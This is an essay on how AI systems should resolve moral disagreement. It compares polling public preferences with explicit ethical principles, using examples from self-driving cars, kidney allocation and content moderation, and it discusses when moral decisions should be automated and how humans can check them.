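*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) argues that people who want machines to share human values often confuse two meanings of "values". The word can mean what people find desirable, which researchers can observe, or ethical principles, which they can't establish by observation alone. Even if few people are honest, it doesn't follow that dishonesty is ethical. Similarly, if most people would have a self-driving car spare the young, concluding that the car ought to do so still requires a moral premise.

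The simplest such premise is that machines ought to reflect observed human preferences. Kim and colleagues reject it because most people cheat a little and whole societies have practised slavery. Designers could show the machine only good examples, but then its ethics would come from whoever selected them. In one project, a robotic wheelchair learned to keep to the right because its designers had chosen suitable pedestrians for it to watch. On a crowded New York street, it might have learned to jostle people instead.

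Supporters of voting could argue from a narrower premise, that when reasonable people disagree and no available option violates anyone's rights, a machine ought to follow a fair vote of those affected. The example of slavery doesn't refute this premise, because slavery violates rights. Elections rest on a similar premise, since the number of ballots for a candidate is also just a fact, and it gives the winner a right to govern only if we accept a principle of democracy. The objection therefore doesn't rule out voting, but it does require designers to state and defend their moral premise, including what they mean by "reasonable" and "fair".

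Kim and colleagues propose that machines use ethical principles to determine what must be true for an action to be right, and use observation to find out whether it is true. They assess an action together with the agent's reasons for it, and apply three principles:

- **Generalisation.** The agent must be able to believe that everyone with the same reasons could act the same way without defeating those reasons. An ambulance driver who uses the siren on every trip to arrive sooner fails this test if other drivers would begin to ignore sirens once all ambulances did so. Whether they would is a question for research.
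- **Utility.** Among the actions that satisfy the other two principles, the agent must choose one that it can rationally believe will produce the most expected benefit for everyone. Where drivers expect others to pull out into moving traffic, doing so may be acceptable. Where nobody expects it, it is dangerous and therefore wrong. Popular opinion matters here because it affects what will happen.
- **Autonomy.** Without informed consent, the agent must not act in a way that it has to believe is incompatible with someone else's ethical plans. Killing or seriously injuring a person is incompatible with nearly all of that person's plans.

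In one of their examples, a pedestrian runs in front of a car while another car follows close behind. If the driver doesn't brake, the car will certainly kill or badly injure the pedestrian, while braking might cause a collision. Only braking satisfies the autonomy principle, so the driver should brake, regardless of what a survey of other drivers would show.

This seems right in the example, but the principle as Kim and colleagues apply it puts too much weight on certainty. Braking would also pass if it had a 99 percent chance of killing two people in the car behind, because the driver could still believe they might survive. In a Moral Machine dilemma, where someone is certain to die either way, both options would fail. Kim and colleagues claim only that each principle is necessary for right action, and perhaps that the three together aren't sufficient. A car that followed these principles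 would still need some other way to choose between certain deaths, which is the problem the vote was meant to solve.

### Prejudice, lost reasons and rights

An answer to a moral survey may not be a moral judgment. Kim and colleagues point out that people may base a preference on personal desire or prejudice instead of on equality or justice. Adding up such preferences doesn't produce utility in the utilitarian sense of something valuable in itself, such as happiness.

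Better questions can partly solve this. Researchers can ask which rule would be right for everyone instead of which car a person would buy, and designers can remove features such as gender. Prejudice is harder to detect in a judgment that the respondent sincerely believes to be moral. The machine has no record of her reasons, and a weight that favours doctors could come from respect for their status or from the thought that they will save other lives.

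Counting people's choices without considering their reasons can also produce a decision that no majority could explain. Suppose three voters must decide whether one patient should get a kidney ahead of another. They all agree that the first patient should get it if and only if he needs it more and isn't to blame for his illness.

| | He needs it more | He isn't to blame | He should get it |
|---|---|---|---|
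| First voter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second voter | Yes | No | No |
| Third voter | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each reason for giving the patient the kidney, but a majority also votes against giving it to him. If he asks why he was passed over, the hospital can't give him a reason that most of the voters accept. A defender of voting could reply that secret ballots don't record reasons either, but an elected government has to argue for what it does, and courts publish their reasoning. If the designers had people vote on the reasons instead, the patient would get the kidney even though two of the three voters think he shouldn't.

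Majorities can also endorse violations of rights. Baum quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that "large segments of humanity have base or evil preferences", in which case including everyone could corrupt the result. The usual remedy is to exclude some options before the vote. This may work well, but it protects people only because the designers exempt certain principles from the vote, so preferences alone no longer justify the machine's rule.

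Some decisions may belong to individuals rather than the public. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, give the example of someone who thinks nudity is wrong and wants her phone to block nude images. Averaging everyone's views on nudity would override her on a matter that is hers to decide. They cite the economist Amartya Sen, who proved in 1970 that a voting procedure can't always respect such personal decisions and also follow every unanimous preference.

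Suppose a household robot can show a nude painting to Ada, to Bo or to nobody. Ada most wants nobody to see it, but would rather see it herself than let Bo see it. Bo most wants Ada to see it, but would rather see it himself than have nobody see it. If Ada may decide whether she sees it, showing it to nobody beats showing it to her. If Bo may decide whether he sees it, showing it to him beats showing it to nobody. But both prefer showing it to Ada over showing it to Bo. Every option loses to another, so the robot's designer has to decide whether it will override one person's choice about what to look at or a preference that both people share.

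### Choices that come before any vote

Baum argues that polling can't spare designers such decisions, because they have to settle three questions before they can count anything.

The first question is standing, or whose views count. A self-driving car that learns only from its passengers gives other people no say in how it drives. The passengers may like to travel fast, while everyone else would benefit from lower fuel use and less pollution. In a study that Baum cites, the way a car was programmed changed its energy efficiency per mile by 13 percent. About a quarter of humanity is under 15, and future generations may vastly outnumber us, but neither group usually gets a vote. An AI system that qualified for a vote could gain a majority by being copied.

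How designers measure those people's views can also change the answer. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. Software that learns from her driving will learn to speed, but if it learns from her views on how she should drive, it may learn to save fuel. He also cites a review of 41 studies of how people discount the future. Their estimates of the annual discount rate ranged from −6 percent, at which future gains are worth more than present ones, to infinity, at which future gains are worth nothing. Differences in how the researchers measured people's views appear to explain much of this range.

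The remaining question is how to combine people's views, which is called aggregation. Besides the choice of voting rule, Baum raises the problem of values that people refuse to trade off. For example, one person may hold that cars must never pollute heavily, and another that nobody may ever restrict how people drive. The sum of these values is undefined if software gives each one infinite weight, and capping the weights misrepresents both people.

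Designers can't settle these questions by a vote alone, because someone must first decide who may take part in that vote. Women in the United States, for example, gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. Baum concludes that wanting to avoid ethics doesn't justify polling, and that the argument from fairness is weakened because polling at most reduces how far designers impose their own views. He thinks it may matter more whether future generations count than whether the machine uses a vote or a moral theory.

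Reducing the designers' influence still has some value. The people who write a constitution also decide who votes and how, and we don't regard every later election as their personal choice. But they usually have to defend those decisions in public, and citizens can amend them. The designers of a voting system for cars would need to accept similar conditions. Otherwise someone could secure a result by changing who votes. Baum, in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, considers even extreme versions, such as using fertility policy to alter who makes up society, and argues that telling good manipulation from bad requires ethics.

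Kevin Baum and Slavkovik extend the argument to the rest of the machine's reasoning. They divide a moral decision into evaluating the options, working out which are permissible, and choosing one. Their example is software that must decide whether to remove a famous war photograph of a naked child. Removing it has one consideration for it, protecting children, and one against, the photograph's status as a historical document. Keeping it has two considerations for it, public access and historical value, and one against.

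Even if the whole public agreed on this list, their agreement wouldn't settle what the software may do. If an option needs at least two considerations in its favour, keeping the photograph is the only permissible option, but if a single consideration against an option rules it out, neither option is permissible. Somebody has to choose between these standards, and a vote on them would need its own voting rule.

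Baum and Slavkovik present their argument as a disagreement with Conitzer and others, who argued in a 2024 paper that social choice theory should guide how AI developers handle conflicting human feedback. The two positions are largely compatible. Developers can use social choice theory to learn what each voting rule does and still be responsible for choosing one, and Baum and Slavkovik accept that machines need to combine people's views. They ask that a system's assumptions be explicit and open to challenge and revision.

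### Improving the preferences first

Some philosophers would keep the vote but improve what goes into it. Robinson reports that Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who worked on the kidney studies, and Joshua Skorburg think the kidney method could help improve ethical decisions in many fields. One way is to replace people's actual preferences with informed or idealised preferences, which they would have if they knew the facts and had thought the matter through.

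Correcting factual errors is the easiest part to defend. If researchers explained the outlook for skin cancer in remission to the respondents in the kidney survey and asked them again, few people would object to using the new answers. Correcting for bias is harder, because the researchers have to decide which preferences are biases. A preference for saving the young could be a prejudice against the old or a considered view that it is better to save more years of life.

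Longer reflection may not lead to better views either. Baum gives the example of David Benatar, a philosopher who reasoned carefully to the conclusion that having children is wrong and that humanity should therefore die out. Most people would prefer the views he held before. The result may also depend on whether people reflect alone or in groups, since discussion can make people more considerate but also lead to groupthink.

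Idealised preferences are also harder to count as anyone's vote. If a model predicts what a woman would think after years of study, and she now thinks the opposite, she can hardly regard its choice as hers. The more the designers idealise people's preferences, the more their case for the machine's rule depends on the idealised views being correct rather than on people having had a say.

Public opinion can also be one input to reflective equilibrium, Rawls's method of revising principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. The philosopher Julian Savulescu and colleagues have proposed a collective version that considers surveys of public attitudes alongside ethical principles. For example, Moral Machine visitors' preference for sparing high-status people conflicts with the principle of equal treatment. Policymakers could reject that preference and keep the one for saving more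 lives, which fits a widely held principle.

This approach avoids deriving an "ought" from a poll, and it produces reasons that a government can publish. It also gives much power to whoever carries it out. Two careful committees could start with the same survey and end with different rules, because one revised a principle where the other dismissed a preference. A committee's members are therefore answerable for their rule and can't defend it by saying that the public chose it.

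### Choosing by moral risk

Robinson looks for a way to choose between these methods when people also disagree about the methods. Suppose some people want a law requiring seat belts because it would save lives, and others oppose it because it restricts freedom. A machine could take a vote and settle on a small fine. But some people may object to voting on the question, and others may object to any method for resolving that dispute. The machine needs some method to start with, so its designers can't avoid making a contested choice.

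She proposes that they choose the method with the least moral risk, which depends on how likely the method is to go morally wrong and how bad the result would be. In her example, a vote that infers people's views on healthcare from their Amazon purchases may be much riskier than a method that draws on moral philosophers' views about a right to healthcare. A vote that used better information could be the less risky of the two.

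This doesn't remove the original problem, because people who disagree about morality will also disagree about how bad each mistake would be. It can still help when most of them would agree about which mistake is worse. For example, if a predicted vote sends food to the wrong pantry, the staff can correct it the next week, but if it puts a prejudice into every car in a fleet, people may die before anyone notices. The second mistake is far worse under most moral views, so designers can reasonably demand more evidence and stronger safeguards for cars than for food donations, even without agreeing on a moral theory.

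### Whether to automate moral decisions at all

The safest choice may be to leave the decision to people. Conitzer's short 2023 paper, *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?*, gives seven reasons why people may still hand moral decisions to machines, and considers how far humans could check the results.

| Reason to automate | Example | Human checks |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A car reacting to a crash ahead | No time for any |
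| Scale | Deciding who sees a sensitive advertisement | Review a sample |
| Complex optimisation | Matching kidney donors and patients | Compare with a plan made by people |
| Better predictions | Choosing a medical treatment | Difficult if people can't follow the reasons |
| Transparent process | Allocating organs or housing | Overruling the machine weakens the benefit |
| Impaired human judgment | Holding back an email written while drunk | Sometimes another person can review it |
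| Lower cost | Deciding which callers to a health hotline reach a person | Review a sample |

Conitzer doesn't claim that any of these reasons is sufficient, and several of them don't require the machine to make the final decision. For example, software could predict the effects of treatments and a doctor could choose between them, at least where the software can explain its predictions.

The kidney exchange is harder to divide this way. Software could offer a committee a short list of plans, but the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of patients, so the software needs some moral standard to decide which plans to list. The committee could still set that standard beforehand and check the chosen plan afterwards.

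An automated process can also be fairer than a human one because nobody can bribe it and auditors can test it on many cases. These advantages largely disappear if officials may overrule it whenever they like. Conitzer suggests a compromise in which only a supermajority of human judges can overrule the machine.

The need for speed is the strongest reason to automate a decision. It also carries the greatest risk, since Conitzer sees no inherent limit to the harm when nobody can review a decision in time. But it justifies only having a machine carry out the decision, not basing the decision on predicted votes, because a legislature has years before a crash to debate a rule and hold a real vote on it.
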